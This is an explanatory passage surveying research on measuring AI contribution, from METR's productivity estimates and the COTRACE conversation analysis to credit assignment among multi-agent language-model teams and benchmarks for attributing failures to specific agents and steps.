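METR also tentatively estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which gives a rough causal effect. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then 0.72 of the current 1.9, or 38%, depends on AI help that Anthropic did not have before. The share is 7% if the pace is 1.1 and 52% if it is 2.9.

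These percentages are consistent with the 26%, which is about who leads the work. They leave out some of AI's contribution because researchers were already using AI during the earlier period, so removing all AI assistance would slow progress by more than the calculated amount.

The estimate of 80% is much less secure than the finding that progress has accelerated. METR could measure the acceleration from benchmark results, but it had no version of Anthropic working without AI to compare against. Outsiders also cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

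### Influence traced through a conversation

A student might type every word of an essay whose central argument came from an AI assistant. Another might dictate every idea and use the assistant only as a typist. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built a system called COTRACE to tell such cases apart. It uses language models to analyse a conversation in four steps:

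1. **Outcomes and actions.** A model identifies what the conversation is meant to produce, such as a plan for a day in Manhattan. It splits each message into small actions, and labels each as shaping the goal, carrying it out or doing something else.
2. **Requirements.** It splits each outcome into conditions that someone could check separately, such as a rest stop after lunch, and records which actions created, revised or deleted each one.
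3. **Influence.** It judges whether each potentially relevant action had a direct connection to a requirement, an implicit one or none. Stating a requirement is direct influence. Asking a question that leads the other party to state one is indirect.
4. **Scores.** It adds up the influence of each party's actions.

For a participant p, a role ρ and a requirement r, the score is

M(p, ρ, r) = Σ I(a → r)

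where the sum runs over all of p's actions a that have the role ρ, and I(a → r) is the strength of an action's influence on the requirement. COTRACE then combines these scores across requirements.

Kim and colleagues applied COTRACE to 638 public conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. Across the four kinds of task, models accounted for 11–26% of goal-shaping and 96–99% of execution. The models rarely set the overall direction but contributed more to specific requirements. In data analysis, they eventually introduced more requirements than the users did.

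The split between shaping and execution may hide some of a model's influence. In a sample of user-created requirements that the assistant had indirectly influenced, 60% followed a draft or other material it had supplied. People often discover what they want when they see a first attempt. If COTRACE labels producing the draft as execution, the new idea raises the assistant's execution score but not its share of goal-shaping.

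COTRACE can also miss decisions that nobody discusses. In data analysis, models supplied 47% of the requirements in ordinary chats but less than 6% in a separate set of conversations with more autonomous agents. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents show less initiative in shaping goals. But if an agent makes a design decision while writing code and doesn't mention it, the conversation may contain no trace of it. Some AI use also never reaches a company's records. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists often kept their use of AI private because colleagues might see it as laziness.

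COTRACE performed well in validation at labeling conversations. In manual checks of randomly chosen dialogues, it was over 90% accurate, and participants who reviewed its analyses of their own conversations gave them an average of more than 4 out of 5 for matching their own perception. These checks do not show whether a user would have thought of a requirement without the assistant. The formula also has no term for a requirement's importance, so the colour of a button could count as much as a rule that prevents double payments.

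In the user study, ten people saw analyses of their own work with an AI, and their estimates of who had contributed what shifted by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. Kim and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people misjudge their contributions. They may be right, since people easily forget who first suggested a detail. But a convincing display could change people's minds even if its figures were wrong. A stronger test would be to show some participants a deliberately altered analysis and check whether their estimates shifted as much.

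### Randomised comparisons

Researchers can't tell from a line count or a trace what a person would have done without the assistant. They can estimate this by randomly assigning who may use AI, or which tasks people may use it for.

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 16 software developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

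METR then ran a second trial with newer tools, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions the new data. Programmers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. This problem is likely to become common as people get used to these tools. The trials predate the current models, so they are better evidence about how to measure an effect than about its size today.

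Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,310 people to create advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Productivity per human worker was 60% higher in the teams with an AI agent, but those teams had one human worker instead of two, so they produced less in total. For example, if each worker in a human pair produces 10 ads, the pair produces 20, while a person with an agent produces 16.

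The teams with AI wrote better text, while the human pairs produced better images. When Ju and Aral ran the ads online, those from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall. An evaluator who scored only the text would have credited the AI with an advantage that did not carry over to the ads' overall performance.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) randomly assigned 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better the other groups' solutions were than those of people working alone without AI.

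| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| Two people | 0.24 | 0.39 |

Adding a colleague improved quality by 0.24 without AI but only 0.02 with it. The assistant seems to have provided much of what a colleague would have added, so each looks less valuable when the other is already there. The smaller gain does not mean that people became worse at their jobs when they had AI.

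### From an average gain to one person's share

Even a perfect trial comparing people who work with and without an AI assistant can't determine one person's share of a joint result, because it doesn't measure what the AI would produce alone. Suppose people produce work worth 40 alone and 60 with the assistant, so the average gain is 20. If the assistant would produce nothing by itself, the Shapley value gives the person 50 and the assistant 10. If it would produce 50 by itself, the shares are 25 and 35. The trial would measure the same gain of 20 in both cases.

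Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of the company's models, has come closer to making the missing comparison. It randomly assigned teams of employees to program a robot dog with or without Claude, and later had a newer Claude model attempt some of the same tasks alone. Together, the tests covered people alone, people with AI, and AI alone. However, they used different models, and the later test left out tasks that required a physical controller. A firm would need to test the same model on the same tasks to calculate shares.

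An average can also hide large differences between people. A 20% average gain could mean that everyone improves by 20%, or that half improve by 60% and the rest get 20% worse. To estimate the effect for one person, a researcher needs many tasks from that person. The developers in METR's first trial completed about 15 each. If the log of completion time has a standard deviation of 0.7, comparing eight tasks with AI and eight without gives a standard error of 0.35, or roughly 35%. That is larger than the average effect in either trial, so a manager could not use such data to rank developers by how much they gain from AI.

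The estimate would also be an average, like the fixed effects of people who move between teams, so it would not show what happened on a particular project. A trace of that project, or a rerun of the AI's part in it, would show more.

### Credit for AI-assisted mathematics

Mathematicians must now settle these questions in public, because AI systems supply important parts of proofs and every paper needs an author. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) reports three competing practices. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

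Part of the disagreement arises because authorship combines credit for an idea with responsibility for the result. If only humans can be authors, readers have somebody to hold responsible, but they may not learn where a proof came from unless the authors disclose it elsewhere. Listing a model as an author shows that it was involved, but a model is not accountable for an error in the way a person or company is. Ye proposes that for certain decisions, institutions require someone who understands the reasoning, stands behind the result and will correct any mistakes. A mathematician could meet that standard for a proof that an AI system found.

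*From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) argues against dividing the work by percentages. Time spent, length of text, number of proof steps, originality and importance could each give a different figure. A short lemma may remove the main obstacle to a theorem, so its length is a poor measure of its importance. Contributions can also depend on each other. For example, a person's reduction of a problem may make an AI-generated lemma possible, and that lemma may then let the person finish the proof.

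They recommend describing AI's role at each of four stages instead:

- **Formulation:** whether people posed the problem, or an AI system refined or originated it.
- **Solution:** whether researchers used a direct prompt, a sustained exchange or an automated search.
- **Verification:** whether the authors, an independent expert or a formal proof checker examined the reasoning. Authors should report separately how they checked any computations.
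- **Exposition:** whether the AI wrote the final account, the authors revised its draft, or people led the writing.

Where possible, authors should also name the components that AI helped to develop, such as a particular lemma or counterexample. If an AI system finds a lemma and a mathematician verifies it, authors should record both facts, because verifying the lemma doesn't change where it came from.

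An account of who did what at each stage is more informative than "70% AI" and helps other researchers understand how the result came about, but it depends on honest and detailed disclosure. When Tian and Narayanan classified recent papers, they had to infer who had done some of the stages, particularly writing the final exposition, because the authors had not said.

They also say that their scheme is not meant to allocate credit. They expect credit for discovery to matter less as AI produces more results, and credit for formulating problems, checking proofs and explaining ideas to matter more. A hiring committee could use their descriptions to look for those skills in a candidate, but a prize committee with a fixed sum to divide would still have to decide how much a good question is worth compared with a proof.

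## Credit among AI agents that can be rerun

Unlike an employer, a developer of AI agents can usually remove, replace or copy a team member and run the same task again. The developer can therefore measure coalition values that an employer could only estimate.

Developers mainly use such comparisons in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to repeat actions that were followed by a high reward. If every agent receives the whole team's reward, an agent that did nothing useful is also reinforced whenever its teammates succeed. Researchers call the problem of giving each agent its own reward "credit assignment".

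### Difference rewards and COMA

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, gave each agent a difference reward, which subtracts what the team would have earned if that agent had taken a fixed default action instead:

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Here G is the team's reward, z is the list of everyone's actions, z₋ᵢ is the same list without agent i's, and cᵢ is the default action. If the default is to do nothing, Dᵢ is the leave-one-out contribution. In one of their simulations, 168 agents chose among the seven nights of the week. They expected any single agent to learn very little from the shared reward, because it also depended on the choices of 167 others.

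The subtracted term does not depend on what agent i does, so an action raises Dᵢ exactly when it raises the team's reward. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, this is true whichever default the designer chooses. Take the software team from the Shapley example, which produced 40 without its AI agent C, or 85 with an older model in C's place. Suppose C can work in two ways, one bringing output to 100 and the other to 90. C's difference rewards are 60 and 50 if the baseline is the team without C, and 15 and 5 if it is the team with the older model. The gap is 10 in both cases, so either reward would teach C to prefer the better way. But C's measured contribution when output is 100 is 60 with the first baseline and only 15 with the second.

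In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, which compares an agent's action with the average of what that agent might have done:

Aᵢ = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(a) Q(s, (u₋ᵢ, a))

Q(s, u) is the expected total reward when the agents take the joint action u in situation s. The sum runs over every action a available to agent i, and πᵢ(a) is the probability that the agent would choose it. A neural network learns to estimate Q, so COMA needs no reruns, but its credits are only as accurate as those estimates.

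Suppose a robot turns left 75% of the time, and the team's expected reward is 10 if it turns left and 6 if it turns right. The average is 9, so the robot gets a credit of 1 for turning left and −3 for turning right. Once it has learned to turn left every time, the average is 10 and its credit is zero, although the team would still lose 4 if it turned right. Zero credit makes sense in training, because the robot has nothing more to learn here, but as a measure of contribution it would give nothing to a robot that always makes the better choice.

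In *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026) object that COMA ignores the correlation between agents and performs poorly in complex tasks. Their method shares half of the team's reward equally and divides the other half by estimated Shapley values. They chose this mixture to keep training stable, since an agent whose contribution is badly estimated might otherwise go a long time without enough reward to learn from.

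### Replaying a conversation

Agents built on language models act by writing messages, and they rarely write the same message twice. Few researchers have studied how to assign credit in teams of these agents. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, and only six of them concern multiple agents.

*The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes a method called C3 that scores individual messages. It keeps the conversation up to an agent's turn, has the agent write several alternative messages from that point, and lets the team continue from each one to a final reward. Suppose one message leads to a correct answer and a reward of 1, while three alternatives lead to rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The message's credit is its reward minus the alternatives' average of 0.33, or 0.67. As in COMA, the baseline is the agent's own usual behaviour.

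*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out that C3 needs more computation as the trace gets longer and the number of messages grows. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes a method for discouraging free-riding that needs less computation. In a chain of two agents, the method has the second agent answer again without the first agent's message and compares the results.

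### SHARP

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, present SHARP, a training method whose full name describes it as "Shapley-based". It works as follows:

1. A planner agent splits a question into subtasks, and worker agents search the web or run code to complete them. One language model plays every role, with a different prompt for each.
2. The team attempts each training question eight times. An attempt earns R = 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and R = 0 if it does not.
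3. For each worker m, the trainer hides that worker's result, keeps the rest of the trace τ and obtains a new final answer. The worker's credit is R(τ) − R(τ without m), which can be 1, 0 or −1.
4. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero.
5. An agent's total reward is 0.9 times R, plus 0.9 times its credit, plus 0.1 times a score for using tools correctly. Training reinforces what the agent did in attempts where this total was above its average.

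The credit in step 3 is a leave-one-out contribution, so SHARP never evaluates the smaller groups that a Shapley value also uses. The credit can therefore differ widely from the Shapley value, which Li and colleagues say it approximates. The table shows three cases with two workers. In each case, the planner answers correctly when it has both workers' results and incorrectly when it has neither.

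| Case | SHARP credit of each worker | Shapley value of each worker | Average that sets the planner's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both results are necessary | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| Either result is enough | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| Only the first result matters | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |

A planner that sends two workers to check the same fact therefore gets no credit if both find it, even when a second check was sensible.

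Training with these credits improved the agents. With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks, 5.7% higher than the 30.81 of the best rival method. The paper's headline figure of 14.05% is SHARP's lead over the average of four multi-agent rivals. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of multistep questions, accuracy was 47.00% without the credits, 47.60% with credit for the planner only, 48.00% with credit for the workers only and 50.76% with both. The two credits are complementary, since using both raised accuracy by more than twice the sum of their separate gains.

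That test had 200 questions, so the total gain is seven or eight more correct answers, and luck could explain much of it. But SHARP also beat the best rival on each of the other three benchmarks. The credits roughly doubled training time, from 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch, but the trained agents used about 9% less text per question.

Li and colleagues also used the credits to sort workers into useful and harmful ones. After training, 13.0% of workers had positive credit, 4.4% had negative credit, and the rest, more than 80%, had zero. They suggest that much of the zero-credit work was redundant or neutral. Some of it may have been redundant only because another worker also found the answer, so neither got credit, as in the table's second row.

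### Shapley values by negotiation and by replay

In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), self-interested agents negotiate payments to one another. In the simplest game, one agent pays 1 to pull a lever, which lets the other escape and gain 10. The pair gains 9 and neither can gain anything alone, so the Shapley value gives each 4.5, and the agent that escapes should pay the other 5.5. For longer tasks, the paper's printed formula replaces what an agent adds to each smaller group with what the full team loses without that agent. Because the weights add up to 1, the result is again leave-one-out, which would give each agent 9 in the lever game.

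They also tested the approach on simulated software companies, comparing its rewards with a benchmark that weights the code, decisions, documents and bug fixes each role produced. Most rewards were close to the benchmark's range, but in one project the chief technology officer received 25% when the range was 5.0% to 11.7%. The benchmark mostly counts activity, so even close agreement with it would be weak evidence of a fair division.

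*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing credit for successful runs by the full Shapley value. To find what a subteam would have produced, the method replays the original trace up to the first turn of an agent outside the subteam. The subteam's agents then write new messages, and a baseline stands in for any missing agent. A judge divides each agent's share among its messages. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments. When either of two agents would have been enough, the Shapley value gives each half the credit, contrary to Yang and colleagues' expectation that duplicating another agent's work would earn almost nothing.

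### How reruns mislead

Removing an agent changes what every later agent reads. Suppose one worker finds out who wrote a book and a second worker then looks up where that author was born. If the trainer hides the first worker's result but keeps the second's, as in SHARP, the answer is still in the trace and the first worker gets no credit. If the trainer instead reruns the second worker without the first result, that worker may identify the author on its own, give up or make an unrelated mistake. The two procedures measure different effects, and neither is simply the first worker's contribution.

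Agents may also detect that a response is missing. In one of SHARP's reruns, the planner wrote that the tool's response "was masked" and guessed 85% from memory. The correct answer was 92%, so the hidden worker received full credit. That credit depended partly on the planner's memory, and would have been zero if the planner had recalled the correct figure.

Chance is a further problem, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose a team solves 70% of tasks with a certain agent and 60% without it, so the agent's average contribution is 0.1. If a developer runs one task once each way and the two outcomes are independent, the measured credit will be 1 in 28% of cases, −1 in 18% and 0 in the rest. Estimating the average with a standard error of 0.05 would take about 180 pairs of runs.

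*Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) reduces this noise by using the same random draws in the real run and the counterfactual one. In the best case, the team would also solve with the agent every task that it solves without the agent, and 36 pairs would be enough. The method requires tools that always return the same result or a stored copy of it, so it does not suit live web search. Even with shared draws, two conversations can diverge once one message differs.

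Grading also adds noise. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) had a language model grade answers three times with its randomness setting at zero. The three grades differed for at least one subteam on 22% of the 206 grading criteria.

Any mistake in the answer key also carries over into the credit. One of SHARP's test questions asked which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist, and the planner answered accordingly. The expected answer was "Democratic-Republican", which the planner gave when the worker's report was hidden. Li and colleagues therefore present the worker as an example of a harmful agent.

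Jiang and colleagues point out that an agent's contribution also depends on its role and when it acts. A checker that reads a draft before the last edit contributes less than one that reads it afterwards, so v(S) is not well defined until the developer decides the order in which the agents act. Removing one agent may require reordering the others.

It is especially hard to say what a team would be like without its planner. If the workers receive no subtasks, they produce nothing, and the planner's leave-one-out contribution is the entire output. Suppose the full team scores 80 but would score 50 if each worker received the original question instead. The planner's contribution is then 30 rather than 80. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline determines what absence means for each role, and suggest replacing the missing agent with a minimal agent or a weaker model of the same kind.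 SHARP never removes the planner, so its planner credit rewards good delegation rather than estimating what the team would lose without the planner.

### Tracing credit through a single run

Jiang and colleagues avoid most of these problems by analysing only the run that took place. Their method requires a rubric, which lists what a good output should contain and how many points each item is worth. It has four steps:

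1. Find each part of the output that earned points.
2. Trace that part back through earlier messages. A language model judges whether an agent introduced the content, passed it on or derived it from something else.
3. List the sets of agents whose work is enough to produce that part, and discard any set that contains a smaller sufficient one.
4. Divide the points by the Shapley value, on the assumption that a subteam would earn them exactly when it includes one of the remaining sets.

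In their example with five agents, A supplies a background fact and B supplies the key evidence. C rewrites B's evidence as a prompt, D summarises the work of A and B, and E uses B's evidence to write the answer that earns the points. Two sets of agents appear sufficient from the trace, {B, E} and {B, C, E}. The method discards the second set because it contains the first. If the answer is worth 10 points, B and E receive 5 each and the others receive nothing.

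The credit each agent receives depends on step 2. If E had worked only from C's rewritten version, the smallest sufficient set would be {B, C, E}, and each of the three would receive 3.3. The language model has to decide which version E used, even though E may have access to both when it writes.

In a medical example, two routes lead to the same diagnosis. A extracts a patient's signs and symptoms and B infers the diagnosis from them, while C reaches it directly from the record. The sufficient sets are {A, B} and {C}. Of the 10 points for the diagnosis, C receives 6.7 and A and B receive 1.7 each. Leave-one-out would give all three nothing, because the remaining agents can still reach the diagnosis when any one is removed.

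The method still assumes that without B, nobody else would have supplied the evidence. Jiang and colleagues checked a related point by deleting the apparent sources of 160 passages and having the same agent write again. The passage reappeared 2% of the time, compared with 96% when they only reworded the sources. This is good evidence that the links the model finds are real, but the test did not look for sources the model had missed or let the rest of the team replace what was deleted.

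They also compared the resulting shares with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions. For each question, three agents worked on separate parts, and the researchers scored all seven subteams. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the exact values, where 1 means an identical order.

| Method | Rank correlation | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring every subteam | 1 | 95.9 |
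| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 54.8 |
| Asking a language model to divide the credit | 0.479 | 13.7 |
| Tracing a single run | 0.814 | 13.7 |

Tracing a single run came closest to the exact ranking and used 85.7% fewer calls than scoring every subteam. But Jiang and colleagues designed this workflow to satisfy the assumptions under which the two methods should agree. The agents worked independently, so removing one could not change what another wrote. The researchers also left out the criteria that the grader had scored inconsistently. With four agents, the correlation fell to 0.665.

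In more realistic workflows with five agents, the researchers had no exact Shapley values, so they damaged each agent's work and measured how far the team's score dropped. For moderate or severe damage, the drops had an average rank correlation of 0.868 with the traced shares. One agent in each workflow only passed text along and ranked last by both measures, which makes agreement easier to achieve.

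The exceptions are more informative. When the researchers removed agents one at a time from a medical safety workflow, the agent that recommended what to do next accounted for 78% of the total loss but had 22% of the traced credit. The agent that assessed risks had 38% of the credit but accounted for 5% of the loss, probably because a later agent could redo its work. In another workflow, an agent that only merged and formatted the others' results had very little credit, yet sabotaging it made the score collapse. A developer who wants to protect the system from failure should guard that agent closely.

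Jiang and colleagues say they "do not claim a unique ground-truth" graph of which agents drew on which others. When they replaced the language model that builds the graph with four others, between 6% and 55% of the links matched. The rankings of agents were much more stable, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.96, but the agents' shares of credit varied more than the rankings did. A developer can therefore have some confidence in the ranking, but a payment based on the shares would depend on which model built the graph.

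### Useful rewards and fair shares

SHARP's results are evidence that its credits are useful for training. They don't show that the credits are correct or fair shares, because a training reward only has to favour better actions over worse ones. It can do that even if its baseline is arbitrary and the credits don't add up to what the team achieved.

The form of reward used in *MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this difference especially clear. A model compares camera images from two robots at a time and estimates which robot is contributing more. *MARS-RA* converts these estimates into scores and adds the change in each robot's score to its reward. In theory, this addition does not change which strategies are best, even if the scores are wrong, though wrong scores may slow learning. Training worked better when the estimates were more accurate, which suggests that the scores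 contain real information about contribution. Even so, Wang and colleagues do not expect the method to recover true Shapley values in practice.

For practical decisions, plain reruns are often more useful than any of these credits. A developer deciding whether to drop an agent can run the system on many new tasks, both with the agent and with its likely replacement. Two companies splitting a fee for their agents' joint work can measure coalition values that human contractors would have to argue about, although they still need to agree on a baseline and a rule for dividing the fee.

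## Blame when a team of AI agents fails

When a team of AI agents fails, the developer has to find out which agent went wrong and at which step to know what to repair. Researchers call this task failure attribution. Since 2025, they have built several benchmarks to test how well language models can do it by reading the team's trace.

### The decisive error

Suppose a team of agents has to report the combined population of a county's three largest towns in 2020:

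1. A planner asks for the three figures.
2. A researcher looks them up but copies the 2010 figure for one town.
3. A checker approves the figures.
4. A coder adds them up correctly.
5. The planner reports the total, which is wrong.

The failure becomes visible at step 5, but the planner only passed on the total it had received. The run would have succeeded if the researcher had copied the right figure.

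In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang, Yin and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. An agent's mistake is a decisive error if the run failed but would have succeeded with that step corrected. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts. In the population run, a more careful checker would also have prevented the failure, but the answer is "researcher, step 2" because that step came first.

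The Who&When benchmark contains 184 logs of failed runs. Of these, 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed, general-purpose team of five agents. The other 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled for each question. Three experts spent 84 hours deciding which agent and step to blame in each log. They read and discussed the logs but did not rerun the tasks with the mistakes corrected. A method's score therefore measures how often it agrees with the experts about what a correction would have achieved.

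### Accuracy since 2025

The best results in 2025, averaged over the two kinds of team, were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Random guessing would have found the right step 11.6% of the time. The two best results came from different methods. GPT-4o was best at finding the agent when it was given the whole log at once, and best at finding the step when it was given the log one step at a time.

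Scores have risen a great deal since then. The table compares the 2025 methods with EMFA, from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), and with newer models prompted directly in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The fixed rule, from *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), always names the last step in hand-built runs and the first step in generated ones, without using any of the run's content. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

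| Method | Agent, hand-built | Step, hand-built | Agent, generated | Step, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Fixed rule | – | 12 | – | 16 |
| GPT-4o, whole log (2025) | 54.3 | 4.4 | 52.7 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 33.6 | 7.9 | 30.6 | 20.4 |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.9 | 35.7 | 65.1 | 52.4 |
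| Opus 4.8 | 78.6 | 39.3 | 61.9 | 46.0 |
| Opus 5 | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |

EMFA's main idea is to work backwards from the visible failure to its source:

1. A language model works out what a successful answer would require and finds the step where the failure became visible.
2. It divides the log into subtasks and records which steps used information from which earlier steps.
3. It follows these links back from the visible failure, then goes forward again and notes where an error entered, spread or disappeared. It also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating something that doesn't work.
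4. It picks up to two suspects from the chain of links and up to two from the loops.
5. It judges whether a small repair at each suspect's step would have rescued the run, and names one agent and step.

In the population example, EMFA should trace the wrong total back through the coder's sum to the researcher's figure. It would treat the coder and the final report as passing on an earlier error.

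GPT-4o clearly does better when it traces the error. When Liao and colleagues had the model pick suspects directly and kept only the final check, step accuracy fell to 19.0% on hand-built teams and 29.4% on generated ones. But on hand-built teams, EMFA beat the best earlier method by only 3.45 points, or two of 58 logs. EMFA also never reruns the team, so the final check is the model's own judgment.

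Newer models do about as well as EMFA without any of this machinery. The comparison is rough because the percentages Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with test sets of only 28 hand-built and 63 generated runs, about half of the benchmark. With 28 runs, a score of 36% has a standard error of about 9 points. Still, the newer models score far higher than GPT-4o with a plain prompt. Much of the weakness researchers found in 2025 was therefore probably due to the model.

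Zheng and colleagues also conclude that small models hold more information about failures than their answers show. The best prompt got 14.3% of steps right on generated runs from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, while a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations got 47.6%. But part of the gap may arise because the classifier, unlike the prompted model, was trained on other labelled runs and could learn which kinds of step the experts tend to blame.

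A developer who inspected only the step that a model named would still look in the wrong place about half the time on generated teams, and more often on hand-built ones. Patterns over many failures may be more dependable. In the 2025 tests, all three of the main methods correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that made decisive errors most often, though they were often wrong about individual runs. This finding covers only one team, but a developer choosing which agent to improve first needs the overall pattern more than the result for any single run.

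### Whether experts agree on the culprit

These scores treat the experts' label as the only correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests that assumption with a benchmark called MP-Bench. Three experts separately read 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, all three blamed 16.2%, two blamed 27.8%, and only one blamed 56.1%.

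Experts disagreed partly because they had different ideas of how the team should have worked. For example, an expert who expects agents to search the web first may blame a decision to start by writing code, while another finds that decision acceptable. In and colleagues conclude that models lost points on earlier benchmarks for reasonable answers, and are better at attributing failures than their scores suggested.

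The figures are weaker evidence against Who&When than they seem, because the experts were not asked for the earliest decisive error alone. For every step that all three experts blamed, there were about 1.7 that two blamed and 3.5 that only one blamed. They could have produced these numbers by agreeing on one main error in every run and disagreeing about several lesser ones. To show that the earliest decisive error is a matter of opinion, researchers would need to ask several experts to identify only that error, each working separately.

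In and colleagues also scored models differently. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often it blamed them, and measured how closely this ranking matched the experts', with 1 being a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on hand-built teams and 0.79 on generated ones, against 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. These are good results for short runs, but the score gives partial credit, so 0.44 isn't directly comparable with the 14.2% from 2025. It would help to know how well one expert's list predicts the other two experts' lists. If experts also scored about 0.44, the models would have little room to improve.

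For debugging, a ranked list is probably more useful than a single name, because the developer can start with the steps that most models flag and stop once they find the fault. On hand-built teams, lists that combined one answer from each of three different models scored 0.48 to 0.50, higher than lists of three answers from any one of those models.

### What a unanimous label shows

Other benchmarks report much more agreement, but most of it comes after discussion. The Who&When experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, then talked until everyone accepted one answer. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar process for 220 failures and also measured agreement before the discussion. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step.

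*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports agreement of 0.91 on the critical step in one of its datasets. Its annotators saw a language model's draft labels and details of how each run had failed. This help can prevent careless mistakes, but the annotators may also have agreed because they saw the same suggestions.

Discussion can improve a label, for instance when one expert has overlooked a line in the log. But experts may also agree by settling on a convention or giving in to a confident colleague, and the final label doesn't show which of these happened. Discussion also can't supply missing evidence, and Who&When's logs record what agents wrote but leave out much of what they read. Chen and colleagues judge that a developer could not reliably identify the culprit from these logs in at least 21% of the runs, yet the experts agreed on an answer for every run.

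Models are also less accurate without this information. In tests by Chen and colleagues, step accuracy was 17% when a model was given only the agents' outputs and 30% when it was given the full trace. Letting the model rerun the team from suspected steps raised accuracy to 33%.

Two groups of experts can also each agree fully among themselves and still contradict each other. The Who&When rule blames the researcher for the wrong population total because it made the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues blame the agent that missed the last chance to recover. If the checker's job was to catch wrong figures, they would blame the checker at step 3. A model that gave this answer would be marked right on their benchmark but wrong on Who&When, even if its analysis of the run was flawless. Consensus shows that experts can apply a rule consistently, but the choice between these rules depends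 on what the developer wants to fix.

### Answer keys that need no experts

One way to avoid these disputes is to plant the error. To build Who&When Pro, researchers introduced a mistake at one step of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause, according to *ReCast* (2026). Some of these runs still have more than one acceptable answer, as *DeFA* (2026) notes, but the evidence for each label is much stronger than an expert's guess about a correction that nobody tried.

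However, planted errors may be too easy to spot. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested a simple classifier on runs from two of the benchmark's systems. It scored the wording of each step's reasoning in isolation and found 100% of the planted errors in one system and 95% in the other. The classifier could not have compared a claim with earlier evidence, which is necessary to notice that the researcher's figure is from the wrong year.

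In one of the two systems, the recorded reasoning also stopped right after the planted error. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%. When they added plausible reasoning to the later steps, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while models without this training lost at most 9. The trained models had learned to locate the error by where the reasoning stopped, which would not help them with ordinary failures.

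A second benchmark in their study mixes planted and natural errors. A classifier that saw one step at a time found 65.7% of the planted errors but 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. The planted and natural errors also came from different kinds of task, so planting may not fully explain the classifier's lower score on natural errors.

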